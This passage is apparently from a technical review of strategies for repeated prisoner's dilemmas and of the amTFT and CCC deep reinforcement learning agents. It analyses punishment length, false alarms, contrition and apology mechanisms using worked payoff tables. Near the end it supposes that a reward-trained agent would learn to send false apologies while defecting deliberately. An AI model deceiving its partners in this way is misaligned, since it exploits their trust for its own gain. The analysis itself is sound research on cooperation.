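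In all these runs, Le Gléau and colleagues told the agents how cooperative everyone was. When the agents using random additions had to work this out for themselves, their partners earned 7.7 more by defecting in the bilateral game and 16.0 more in the circular one. Safety fell to about −13 and −14 respectively, close to the −15 of an agent that cooperates unconditionally. The agents were mostly failing to notice defection, and an incentive that adapts to the partner's behaviour cannot shrink if the agent does not see the cheating.

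## How long to punish

Besides deciding how often an agent should forgive, its designer must choose the punishment length k, the number of steps for which the agent plays the defecting policy after judging that its partner has defected. If k is too small, a selfish partner can still gain overall by defecting, even after being punished. If k is too large, each false alarm makes both players lose a long stretch of cooperation.

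### The shortest punishment that deters

Suppose that nobody makes mistakes and the agent notices every defection. A partner who defects once gains T − R. The agent then defects for k steps, and the partner can do no better during those steps than defect too, so it gets P instead of R each time. The defection fails to pay if

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) > T − R.

With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the partner gains 2 points by defecting and loses 2 in each step of mutual defection that follows. At δ = 0.9, one step of punishment takes away only 1.8 points after discounting, which is less than the gain, so deterrence takes two steps, for a total loss of 3.42.

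Tit-for-tat needs only one step of punishment because the partner must cooperate to end it, and loses 3 points by doing so instead of the 2 it would lose by defecting. A punishment of fixed length ends whatever the partner does, so the partner can defect until it is over and lose less at each step.

Longer punishments can deter less patient partners, but the benefit soon runs out. With the same payoffs, the partner's discount factor δ must exceed these values:

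| Punishment length k | Smallest δ at which it deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never deters |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| Permanent | 0.50 |

If the partner values the future as much as the present, the condition reduces to k > (T − R)/(R − P). In the donation game this is k > c/(b − c), so the punishment must be long when the net benefit of cooperation, b − c, is small.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

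Win-stay, lose-shift is the simplest strategy with a punishment of this kind. Its rule of cooperating only after matching moves amounts to repeating a move that earned T or R and changing one that earned P or S. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported its success in simulated populations with errors, and attributed this partly to its ability to correct mistakes. If Ann and Ben both use it and Ann defects by accident in round 3, they recover in two rounds:

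| Round | Ann | Ben | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | Ann makes a mistake |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Ann stays after a 5, Ben shifts after a 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both shift after a 1 |

Few simple strategies can do this. Sixteen deterministic strategies depend only on the last round, and *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists how often each cooperates with itself when errors are rare. Only three cooperate almost all the time, and of these only win-stay, lose-shift can be stable against selfish alternatives.

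It recovers quickly, but the pair loses 5 points in total from the accident and the round of mutual defection. With 1% noise, each player averages about 2.95 points a round, slightly less than the 2.97 that generous tit-for-tat earns with q = 1/3. Generous tit-for-tat takes longer to recover on average, but the pair loses only 1 point from each one-sided defection, compared with 4 from a round of mutual defection.

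A permanent defector exposes the weakness of a one-step punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates, gets 0 and shifts to defection. It then gets 1 and shifts back to cooperation, only to get 0 again. As Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, point out, the defector exploits it in every other round and averages (T + P)/2. Cooperating is better only if

2R > T + P,

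which in the donation game means b > 2c. This is the deterrence condition for k = 1 without discounting.

With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, defecting forever against win-stay, lose-shift earns as much as cooperating with it, since every two rounds of defection earn 5 + 1 and every two rounds of cooperation earn 2 × 3. Errors give the defector an advantage, because they disrupt cooperation more than exploitation. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* reports that, at an error rate of 0.1%, two win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.995 each, while a player who almost always defects averages 2.999 against one of them. A similar calculation for 5% noise gives 2.78 and 2.93.

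This small advantage probably explains why the learning agents of Mahadew and Shock exploited win-stay, lose-shift. Mutual cooperation collapsed in those matches as soon as there was any noise, yet the learners' scores stayed high. They had settled into a cycle of defecting on a cooperating partner and then going through one round of mutual defection. The cycle averages 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation. Different payoffs, or a punishment one round longer, would have removed the advantage.

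When b is well above 2c, win-stay, lose-shift does very well in evolutionary models. Imhof and colleagues calculated the long-run behaviour of a population of 10,000 in which successful strategies spread and new ones occasionally appear. The available strategies were always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. At b = 2.5c, the whole population used win-stay, lose-shift about 97% of the time. At b = 2c, it used always-defect 92% of the time. When they added a generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1 at b = 2c, the whole population used that strategy 67% of the time. Where one round of punishment is barely enough, a strategy that usually punishes for longer does better.

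The evolutionary success of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on exploiting unconditional cooperators. If the strategy defects against one by accident, it receives 5 points, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting until another error interrupts it. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading through a population and leaving an opening for defectors, but a designer may not want an agent that, in a single match, exploits a partner that has done nothing wrong.

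The recovery also requires both players to move at the same time. If they take turns instead, and each compares its own last move with its partner's, one accidental defection starts a sequence of defect, defect, cooperate that repeats indefinitely. This happens because each player keeps responding to a mismatch that the other has already responded to. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that, among strategies that remember one round, stable cooperation in such a game with errors requires some randomness. After mutual defection, a player has to cooperate with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate.

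### All-or-none strategies

A player with a longer memory can punish for more than one round and still recover from mistakes. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, looked for strategies that keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to mutual cooperation within a fixed number of rounds after an error, and answer any defection against a cooperator with at least k rounds of defection.

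Hilbe and colleagues proved that essentially one kind of strategy has all three properties. It cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or nobody did. They call it AONₖ, for "all-or-none". *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) had already used that name for similar behaviour in group games. With k = 1 it is win-stay, lose-shift. With k = 2, a one-sided defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again.

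The strategy is stable if k is at least (T − R)/(R − P), which in the donation game means b/c must be at least (k + 1)/k. A longer punishment therefore keeps cooperation stable at a lower b/c, but it also makes each error reduce payoffs more.

The cost is easy to calculate, because two AONₖ players who see the same moves always intend the same thing. Their moves differ only when exactly one of them slips, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Both intend to cooperate if this has not happened in any of the last k rounds, so the probability is

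[1 − 2ε(1 − ε)]ᵏ.

The table gives the resulting share of cooperative moves, including the slips themselves.

| Punishment length k | Smallest b/c without noise | Cooperation at ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97% | 86% | 76% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 79% | 64% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 81% | 38% | 21% |

At 10% noise, players who punish for five rounds cooperate less often than two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate 50% of the time. A slip during the punishment counts as a new mismatch and restarts the five rounds, which lowers cooperation further.

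Hilbe and colleagues checked the theory by testing all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, with an error rate of 1%. Only eleven were both cooperative and stable for some ratio of b to c between 1 and 10. Four were equivalent to AON₂, four to AON₁, and three were versions of AON₁ that wait a round before punishing. The AON₂ group needed a b/c of about 1.53 to be stable and cooperated 95% of the time, compared with 2.04 and 97% for the AON₁ group. Noise raised both thresholds slightly.

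Punishment length and forgiveness are partly interchangeable. An agent that forgives each defection with probability 1/(k + 1) punishes a constant defector for k rounds on average before cooperating again. Hilbe and colleagues note that this agent resists constant defectors under the same condition as AONₖ, so forgiving each defection with probability 1/3 deters them as effectively as punishing for two rounds. The generous strategy is more open to gradual replacement by unconditional cooperators, whom defectors can then exploit. This matters in an evolving population, but much less to a designer who fixes the agent's strategy in advance.

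### How amTFT calculates the length

The number of steps needed in a board game depends on the position, so an amTFT agent calculates k whenever its partner's debits pass the limit. It simulates two ways for the game to continue. In one, both players follow their cooperative policies throughout. In the other, both play their defecting policies for k steps and then return to cooperation. The agent compares the partner's average total reward in the two cases and chooses k so that

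V(cooperate throughout) − V(defect for k steps, then cooperate) > α × debit,

where V is the partner's expected reward from the moment the punishment begins. Lerer and Peysakhovich print the two values in the opposite order in their main text. No punishment could satisfy that version, since its left side would be negative, and their proof uses the order given here.

Raising the severity factor α, which must be above 1, makes defection less attractive, at the price of making false alarms more expensive.

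The same α can produce punishments of very different lengths in different games. Lerer and Peysakhovich's match scores give a rough estimate of these lengths, assuming the loss from mutual defection is spread evenly over a match. In Coins, two defectors each earn 66 points less than two cooperators. A player gains about 1 point by taking a coin of the wrong colour, so at α = 1.5 the punishment must make that player lose 1.5 points, which takes about 2% of the match. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, a player also gains 1 point by scoring, but under mutual defection each player loses only about 6 points over the whole match, so the same punishment would take a quarter of it.

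A false alarm of that size therefore does about ten times as much harm in Pong, relative to the value of cooperation. This may partly explain why two amTFT agents lose a larger share of the benefits of cooperation in Pong than in Coins. Long punishments also need a patient partner, one that hardly discounts future rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich's training method was unstable with so little discounting, so they could not train a learner against amTFT in Pong.

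The published pseudocode is ambiguous about the debit. One line calculates k from the partner's accumulated total, but the next sets the punishment using the limit. The difference is negligible when debits are small, because the total then barely exceeds the limit when punishment starts, but it can matter after one large offence. For example, suppose the limit is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, α = 1.5, and a defection gains the partner 2 points. If the punishment is based on the total, it must take more than 3 points from the partner, which requires two steps. If it is based on the limit, it must take more than 1.5, so one step is enough, but that step takes back only the 2 points the partner gained. The version in the paper's text, which multiplies the debit by α, is the one that deters defection.

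### The guarantee and its proof

Lerer and Peysakhovich's Theorem 1 concerns an idealised amTFT agent that has the exact policies and values and punishes any positive debit without waiting for it to reach a limit. Let G be the most that a partner can gain from a single departure from its cooperative policy. If, in every state, the partner's value from permanent cooperation exceeds its value from permanent defection by more than G/δ, a fully informed partner maximises its reward by playing the cooperative policy while the amTFT agent cooperates and the defecting policy while it punishes.

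The theorem also requires any two cooperative policies to work together and to divide the rewards in the same way. It further assumes that the defecting policy is the partner's best reply during a punishment, whatever the state and however long the punishment lasts. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this assumption π^D-dominance.

The proof has four steps:

1. With the amTFT agent's behaviour fixed, the partner faces an ordinary decision problem. The situation at any moment consists of the state of the game and the number of punishment steps left.
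2. In such a problem, a plan is the best possible if the partner cannot gain by departing from it for one step and then following it again. It is therefore enough to check single departures.
3. During a punishment, π^D-dominance means that no departure from the defecting policy pays.
4. During cooperation, a departure gains at most G. The punishment starts one step later, so its cost to the partner counts only δ times as much. Permanent defection would cost more than G/δ. Rewards are bounded and the distant future counts for little, so some finite punishment must also cost more than G/δ. After discounting, that is more than G, and the departure does not pay.

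The last step shows that a long enough punishment exists, but the rule for choosing k does not quite guarantee that the agent will find it. The rule requires only that α be above 1, but the argument requires it to be at least 1/δ. With the discount rate of 0.98 that Lerer and Peysakhovich used for training in Coins, that minimum is only 1.02. If α is very large, there may be no punishment long enough to satisfy the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, permanent mutual defection loses a player 20 points, counted from the moment it starts. If a defection gained 2 points, no punishment could satisfy the rule with α at 10 or above.

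If π^D-dominance fails, the partner can find a better way to play during the punishment than the ready-made defecting policy, so it loses less reward than the simulations predict. Lerer and Peysakhovich expect the defecting policy to be a good enough approximation in most cases. Where it is not, they suggest training another learner against the punishing agent, letting it observe how much of the punishment remains, and using that learner's rewards to calculate k.

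### What false alarms cost

Without errors, punishments don't need to be short, because the threat alone prevents defection and the agent never has to carry it out. With false alarms, the agent sometimes punishes an honest partner, and a longer punishment then means more lost cooperation. The following model is a simple illustration, not a published result. At each cooperative step, the agent wrongly concludes with probability f that an honest partner has defected. After a false alarm, both players defect for k steps and then return to cooperation together.

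The players cooperate for 1/f steps on average between false alarms, so punishment takes up a share

kf/(1 + kf)

of their time. With f = 0.02, this is 3.8% at k = 2, 17% at k = 10 and 50% at k = 50.

The agent will also miss some real defections. Let d be the probability that it detects one. A partner that defects raises its chance of punishment from f to d, and each punishment replaces k steps at the average payoff v with k steps at P. Leaving out discounting, defection fails to pay if

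(d − f)k(v − P) > T − R, where v = (R + kfP)/(1 + kf).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with d = 0.5 and f = 0.02, two steps are no longer enough, because the left side is 1.85 and the right side is 2. Three steps raise the left side to 2.72.

For these payoffs, the condition simplifies to k > 1/(d − 2f). If the agent is less than twice as likely to punish after a real defection as after cooperation, no punishment is long enough to meet it. A longer punishment also lowers v, so the partner has less cooperation to lose.

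By the formula, the length should also depend on the agent's standard of evidence. A lenient agent has a low f and a low d, so it punishes less often and must therefore punish for longer each time.

| Detection probability d | False-alarm rate f | Shortest k that deters | Time an honest pair loses | Average steps until a constant defector is caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 17% | 1.1 |
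| 0.5 | 0.02 | 3 | 6% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 6 | 1.2% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 21 | 0.2% | 20 |

In this table, rare long punishments waste far less time than frequent short ones. Apart from the rounding of k, the share of time lost is f/(d − f), so it depends only on the ratio of false alarms to detections. Requiring more evidence is worthwhile if it reduces false alarms by a larger factor than detections. In the earlier ten-round example, requiring three defections instead of one reduced false alarms to about a ninth of their previous level and detections to about three quarters.

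Impatience limits what a designer can achieve with longer punishments. At δ = 0.9, even permanent punishment takes no more than 18 points from the partner, so a 5% chance of it means an average loss of at most 0.9 points, which can't outweigh an immediate gain of 2. The length of the game also matters, because a constant defector that goes unpunished for 20 steps may already have taken most of the available points, and a partner near the end of the game has little left to lose.

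An amTFT agent depends less on catching each offence because it adds up a partner's small gains and punishes for the total once it passes a limit. Gains that go unpunished at first still count towards later punishment, unless the game ends before the total passes the limit. The severity factor therefore doesn't need to make up for a low chance of detection, as it would if the agent assessed each move separately and kept no record of those it left unpunished.

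The model's most questionable assumption is that both players see the same signal. AONₖ players do, as long as they read each other's moves correctly. They may disagree about who made the mistake, but both see that their moves differed and count the same number of rounds before cooperating. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, longer memory no longer raised cooperation much when players remembered only how often each had cooperated, not in which rounds.

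Two amTFT agents have no such shared signal and may retaliate against each other's punishments, so they lose at least as much time as the table shows.

### Longer punishments for repeat offenders

A fixed punishment makes persistent defection unprofitable but does not stop it. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that an amTFT agent could raise α after each punishment, so that each punishment is longer than the last. They do not report testing this.

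Similarly, the simplest version of Gradual, a strategy from prisoner's dilemma tournaments, answers its partner's nth defection by defecting n times. After each punishment it cooperates for two rounds whatever its partner does, which gives the partner a chance to resume cooperating.

Escalation further deters a partner that plans ahead, because an offence brings an immediate punishment and also lengthens every later one, including those triggered by false alarms. Escalation won't deter a partner that always defects, but it still limits the damage, because the agent spends more and more of the game protecting itself.

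The same mechanism also harms an honest partner. False alarms continue for as long as the game does, and an agent that only counts alarms cannot tell an honest partner with a long history from a cheat with a short one. The table compares three rules in the model above, with d = 0.5 and f = 0.02, assuming that alarms come at their average intervals.

| Length of the nth punishment | Steps in which a constant defector exploits the agent, out of 1,000 | Time an honest pair loses in 1,000 steps | In 10,000 steps |
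|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 400 | 6% | 6% |
| n | 86 | 15% | 50% |
| Doubles each time (1, 2, 4, …) | 20 | 51% | 93% |

The second rule lengthens punishments as Gradual does, and the third resembles an amTFT agent that doubles α after each offence. Both protect the agent well against a constant defector. But an honest pair loses half of a 10,000-step game under the second rule and nearly all of it under the third. By the end of such a game, the third rule works almost like Grim trigger. Under the fixed rule, the loss does not grow with the length of the game.

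An agent could avoid most of this loss by lengthening its punishments only when it has punished more often than false alarms can explain. With three-step punishments, an honest partner would set off about 19 false alarms in a 1,000-step game, and rarely more than 30. A constant defector would trigger 30 punishments in about 150 steps. The agent could therefore keep k at 3 for the first 30 punishments and raise it only after that. A partner that defected occasionally could stay below this number, but the three-step punishment would already make each of its defections unprofitable on average. The agent would need a reasonable estimate of f, which it could get by playing simulated games against its own cooperative policy. This estimate would probably be too low for separately trained partners that cooperate in a different way, because the simulated games would not include them.

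## Contrition, amends and the return to cooperation

Two amTFT agents can keep a feud going because each treats the other's punishment as a new offence. Generous tit-for-tat limits such feuds by leaving some defections unpunished, and win-stay, lose-shift ends them with a round of mutual defection. Contrition ends them by having a player who defected by mistake accept the punishment without retaliating. For contrition to work, the players need a record of which defections were justified.

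### Standing and contrite tit-for-tat

Robert Sugden proposed a strategy called contrite tit-for-tat in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, and Robert Boyd took up the idea in 1989 in a paper on how mistakes can make cooperation stable. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give each player a standing, good or bad, and update it after every round:

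- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects stays in good standing only if it was already in good standing and its partner was in bad standing.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

Contrite tit-for-tat starts by cooperating. It defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. Suppose Ann and Ben both use it, and Ann defects by mistake in round 3:

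| Round | Ann | Ben | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Standing afterwards (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | Bad, good |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | Good, good |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Good, good |

Two tit-for-tat players would make the same moves in rounds 3 and 4, but Ann would then retaliate in round 5. Here she does not retaliate, because Ben's defection was justified. Each player loses 1 point compared with steady cooperation.

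Accepting the punishment is in Ann's interest. If she defected again in round 4, she would get 1 point instead of 0, but she would still be in bad standing, and Ben would go on defecting until she cooperated. With these payoffs, she does better by cooperating at once if δ is above one third. Ben also gains by punishing her, since he gets 5 points instead of 3 and keeps his good standing. Neither player gains by defecting in the first place if δ is above two thirds.

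Following the rule is therefore the best reply to a partner who follows it, whatever has just happened. This matters in a noisy game because errors eventually produce every situation. Tit-for-tat is not always the best reply to itself. When δ is above two thirds, a player whose tit-for-tat partner has just defected does better not to retaliate, and when δ is below two thirds, the player does better to defect from the start.

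The long-run level of cooperation has a simple formula if all errors are execution errors. While the players' standings are equal, both mean to cooperate, and the standings become unequal if exactly one player slips, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). They become equal again when the offender cooperates as intended, with probability 1 − ε. The standings are therefore unequal in a share 2ε/(1 + 2ε) of rounds. In those rounds the players cooperate half the time on average, and in the others they cooperate with probability 1 − ε, so overall they cooperate in a fraction

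1/(1 + 2ε)

of rounds. This is 98% at an error rate of 1%, 91% at 5% and 83% at 10%.

Generous tit-for-tat reaches exactly the same levels when it forgives half of all defections. That rate is well above the safe limit, which is one third for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Contrite tit-for-tat largely avoids this trade-off between forgiveness and safety when all errors are execution errors. It punishes every unjustified defection, and a partner that always defects gains no more against it than against tit-for-tat.

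Contrite tit-for-tat also spread well in simulated evolution. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 populations from always-defect, introduced random new strategies and reversed one move in a thousand. When they raised the temptation payoff T to 5.5, contrite tit-for-tat or close variants prevailed in 79 populations. When they lowered T to 3.5, these strategies prevailed in 71, while 20 populations settled on win-stay, lose-shift or its variants and 9 got stuck alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the players moved in turn instead of simultaneously, every population settled on contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it. Win-stay, lose-shift fails to recover from a mistake when players take turns.

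A player cannot always work out standing from the last few moves. If two players have been defecting alternately for a long time, only the one who defected first is in bad standing, and a player who remembers only the last ten rounds cannot tell which one that was.

### When the players disagree about who erred

Contrite tit-for-tat loses its advantage when the error is one of perception. Suppose Ann misreads Ben's cooperation as defection in round 2:

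| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's view | Ben's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Ben defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | She punished Ben, and he accepted it | Ann defected without cause |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Ben defected without cause again | He punished Ann, and she accepted it |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | She punished Ben, and he accepted it | Ann defected without cause again |

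If players never slip and only misread each other, contrite tit-for-tat is the same strategy as tit-for-tat. Each player defects only when it believes it has been provoked, so by its own record it is always in good standing and has nothing to make amends for. After a misreading, the two players alternate between cooperating and defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would, and average 2.5 points a round. Cooperation falls to one half in the long run.

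Real partners would probably make both kinds of error. Let s be the share of errors that are misreadings. If errors are rare, the players spend nearly all their time in one of three conditions: cooperating, alternating, or both defecting, each believing the other is to blame. Misreadings start feuds and sometimes deepen them, while either kind of error can end one. Equating the rates of transition in each direction between conditions gives relative frequencies of 1 for cooperation, 2s for alternation and s² for mutual defection. The share of cooperative moves is then 1/(1 + s).

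| Share of errors that are misreadings | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| All | 50% |

The total error rate cancels out of this formula, as it did for tit-for-tat. At an error rate of 1%, generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 cooperates about 97% of the time, and the kind of error makes little difference. It therefore cooperates more often than contrite tit-for-tat once misreadings make up more than a few per cent of the errors.

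Contrition therefore depends on both players agreeing about who erred, as Boyd and Mathew (2021) also point out. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the same problem in conflicts between groups that disagree about their history. Each side thinks the other owes it an apology, so neither offers one. Most formal theories of cooperation leave this problem out because they assume that the players share a single known history.

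Boyd and Mathew propose arbitration. When two partners disagree about what happened, a third party decides, and both act on the decision. An occasional wrong decision does less damage than a disagreement, because the player who loses can accept one punishment and end the dispute. Arbitration must take little from the players' payoffs and be reasonably accurate, or they will do better without it.

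A player can also avoid the need for agreement by using Prudent Pavlov (Pavlov is another name for win-stay, lose-shift). This strategy, designed by Boerlijst and colleagues, labels its own defections and ignores its partner's standing. Two Prudent Pavlov players recover from a slip just as two players of the all-or-none strategy AON₂ do. They recover from a misreading in the same way, because both players see the defection that follows. Like win-stay, lose-shift, Prudent Pavlov exploits unconditional cooperators, but a permanent defector exploits it only in every third round.

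### Comparing the ways back

The table compares how pairs of identical players recover from a single mistake. It shows the number of rounds without mutual cooperation and the total points the pair loses, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. "No end" means the feud lasts until another error interrupts it. Remorse is a stricter contrite strategy from Boerlijst and colleagues that cooperates only when it is in bad standing or after mutual cooperation.

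| Strategy | Rounds lost, execution error | Points lost | Rounds lost, misread cooperation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No end | No limit | No end | No limit |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 on average | 3 | 2 on average | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | No end | No limit |
| Remorse | 3 | 6 | No end | No limit |
| Prudent Pavlov | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

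Contrite tit-for-tat loses the least payoff after execution errors but is among the worst strategies after misreadings. A designer could add a little generosity to it. If each player forgave one defection in ten at random, a misreading would cause nine one-sided defections on average instead of an endless feud, and execution errors would reduce payoffs no more than before.

Recovery also depends on the partner's strategy. A contrite player that defects by mistake against a tit-for-tat player accepts one retaliation, and both then cooperate. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, however, it retaliates against the contrite player's justified punishment, and the feud continues. Contrition therefore repairs a partner's mistakes only if the partner is contrite too.

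This helps to explain the results of *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995), which compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift. Wu and Axelrod used the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament and added random errors in carrying out moves. *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993) describes the software, which runs all 63 programs with an adjustable amount of noise. Wu and Axelrod also ran an ecological simulation, in which strategies that score well make up a growing share of the field.

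In the tournament, generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against strategies that had not adapted to noise. Once the other strategies had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without opening itself to exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. The noise affected only how players carried out their moves, so they always agreed about what had happened. This made the tournament a favourable test for contrition, and its results provide little evidence about games in which players misread each other.

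Two strategies that each recover well from errors with copies of themselves may not recover with each other. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against a contrite tit-for-tat player, they fall into a three-round cycle in which the win-stay player defects alone, then both defect, then the contrite player defects alone. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that each averages 2.33 points a round over the long run, however rare the errors are, although either would get almost 3 with a copy of itself. Contrite tit-for-tat and Remorse average 2.71 together. Agents from different designers would thus need a shared convention for restoring cooperation, as well as a willingness to restore it.

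### How amTFT returns to cooperation

As Lerer and Peysakhovich note, an amTFT agent returns to cooperation after k steps no matter what its partner did in the meantime, so the partner doesn't have to show contrition.

The agent can't show contrition either, because it keeps no record of its own departures from the cooperative policy and so can't tell when it is being punished for one. If it defects by accident and its partner punishes it, it retaliates, and the two can fall into the same cycle as after a false alarm.

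The rule lets a partner make amends before a punishment starts, but no sacrifice can shorten a punishment that has begun. A move that loses the partner points counts as a negative debit, so a partner that has gained 2 points by defecting can cancel them by later giving up 2. Because the agent measures the partner's loss and ignores its own gain, a sacrifice that helps no one counts as much as one of the same size that benefits the agent.

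### Flowers and lock-in in CCC

A CCC agent cooperates again only when its total reward rises back above its threshold. Its partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize."

The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate how many rounds a partner must cooperate to make amends. With a slack of 0.1, the theoretical threshold is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points a round. Suppose the agent is defecting and its total score is 20 points below the total required by this threshold. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 points a round while the required total rises by 2.7, so the gap shrinks by 2.3 a round and closes after nine rounds. If the partner defects, the agent gets only 1 point a round and the gap grows by 1.7.

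Flowers have an advantage over contrition because they work even when the players disagree about who is to blame, since the agent responds to its rewards and doesn't need to know why they changed. For the same reason, an innocent partner may have to make amends for the agent's bad luck. The partner must also notice that the agent is punishing it, which in Fishery it can infer only from its own catch.

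A CCC agent never makes amends. When its reward is low, it plays the defecting policy, whatever its partner needs. Peysakhovich and Lerer's guarantee of long-run cooperation doesn't cover two CCC agents, because it requires a partner that always plays the cooperative policy. If both agents are below their thresholds, both defect. If mutual defection also yields less than the threshold, neither agent's total reward can catch up, and they defect for the rest of the game.

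In the prisoner's dilemma, a single early mistake is enough. Here agent B slips in round 2:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Total points (A, B) | Threshold after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 3, 8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 8, 8 | 8.1 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 9, 9 | 10.8 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | 10, 10 | 13.5 |

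After round 3 the agents are only 0.1 points below the threshold, and one round of mutual cooperation would put both back above it, but neither will cooperate first. The shortfall then grows by 1.7 points a round, so mutual defection becomes harder to end the longer it lasts. After 100 rounds of it, the agents would need more than 560 rounds of mutual cooperation to get back to the threshold. Contrite tit-for-tat has no growing shortfall, because one cooperative move restores a player's standing however many times it has defected.

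The danger of lock-in is greatest at the start. If B first slips between rounds 3 and 9, A retaliates once and both then cooperate. From round 10 onwards, A has enough surplus to ignore a single slip. More slack also helps, but with these payoffs it rules out lock-in only above two thirds, where the agent would tolerate most of the damage a full-time defector can do. Peysakhovich and Lerer's variant with separate thresholds for starting and ending punishment makes escape harder, because the agents have to reach the higher threshold.

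The published scores show little sign of lock-in. Two CCC agents did as well as two pure cooperators in the Pong Player's Dilemma and slightly better in the risky version. If one ordinary game in fifty had locked in near the start, their average would have been about −0.1 instead of 0. The working version of CCC is better protected against lock-in than the example above because its threshold allows for early bad luck. It would be less protected if a separately designed partner's way of cooperating was less profitable than the simulations predict.

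A designer could remove the trap by having the agent cooperate for a trial period after a long stretch of mutual defection. The agent would also have to cancel the accumulated shortfall. Otherwise it would return to defecting as soon as the trial ended, even if its partner had cooperated throughout.

### What a contrite deep RL agent would need

A contrite version of amTFT would check its own moves as well as its partner's. Whenever the agent's move differed from the one its cooperative policy recommended, it would simulate the game from both moves and estimate its own gain. If that gain was large enough to provoke its partner, the agent would expect a punishment and stop recording debits until the punishment ended.

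Suppose agent A defects by accident in the prisoner's dilemma and agent B responds with a two-step punishment. A would recognise that its defection had gained it 2 points and excuse the punishment, and both would cooperate once it ended. A could defect during the punishment without causing a new dispute, because B records no debits while punishing. The pair would then lose 9 points in total, including the loss from the original slip. If A cooperated during the punishment, they would lose only 3, but A would get 0 points a step instead of 1.

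The agent would have to know roughly how long its partner would punish it. The feud would begin as before if the agent excused too few steps, and its partner could defect without being punished if it excused too many. Two copies of the same agent could calculate this length, since they share a severity factor and a limit on debits, but an agent would not know a stranger's settings.

Checking its own moves would help the agent only with slips it could recognise. If an estimation error causes a false alarm, the agent believes its punishment is justified, and the two agents are in the same position as Ann and Ben after a misreading. Even when both can see the whole board, they may disagree about whether a move was an offence.

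The two agents could be made to agree by taking their debits from the same value model or the same batch of simulations. The shared estimates would still sometimes be wrong, but both agents would have the same errors, so an agent wrongly found to have defected could accept a single punishment, as under arbitration. Separately owned agents would need some reason to trust the shared model, and a cheating agent that learned where the model errs could exploit both the model and its partner.

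No published deep reinforcement learning agent appears to combine these parts. Lerer and Peysakhovich left explicit signalling between amTFT agents to future work. In the closest study they cite, by Crandall and colleagues, machines play simple games with people and choose messages from a fixed set.

### Apologies

A player who defects by accident could say so. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment on such messages by Arechar, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, *I'm Just a Soul Whose Intentions Are Good* (2016). Participants in a noisy repeated game could tell their partners which move they had intended. They could lie without penalty, but most were honest. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high, but reduced it when the returns were lower.

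A learning agent trained only for reward has no similar reluctance to lie. If its partner excused every defection that came with an apology, the agent would learn to defect and apologise in every round, earning 5 points each time. The partner can limit this by capping the number of apologies it accepts. With an error rate of 5%, an honest player slips about five times in 100 rounds and has about a 1% chance of slipping more than ten times. A cap of ten apologies per 100 rounds would therefore rarely lead the partner to reject an honest player's apology, although a cheat could still add about five deliberate defections to its five accidental ones.

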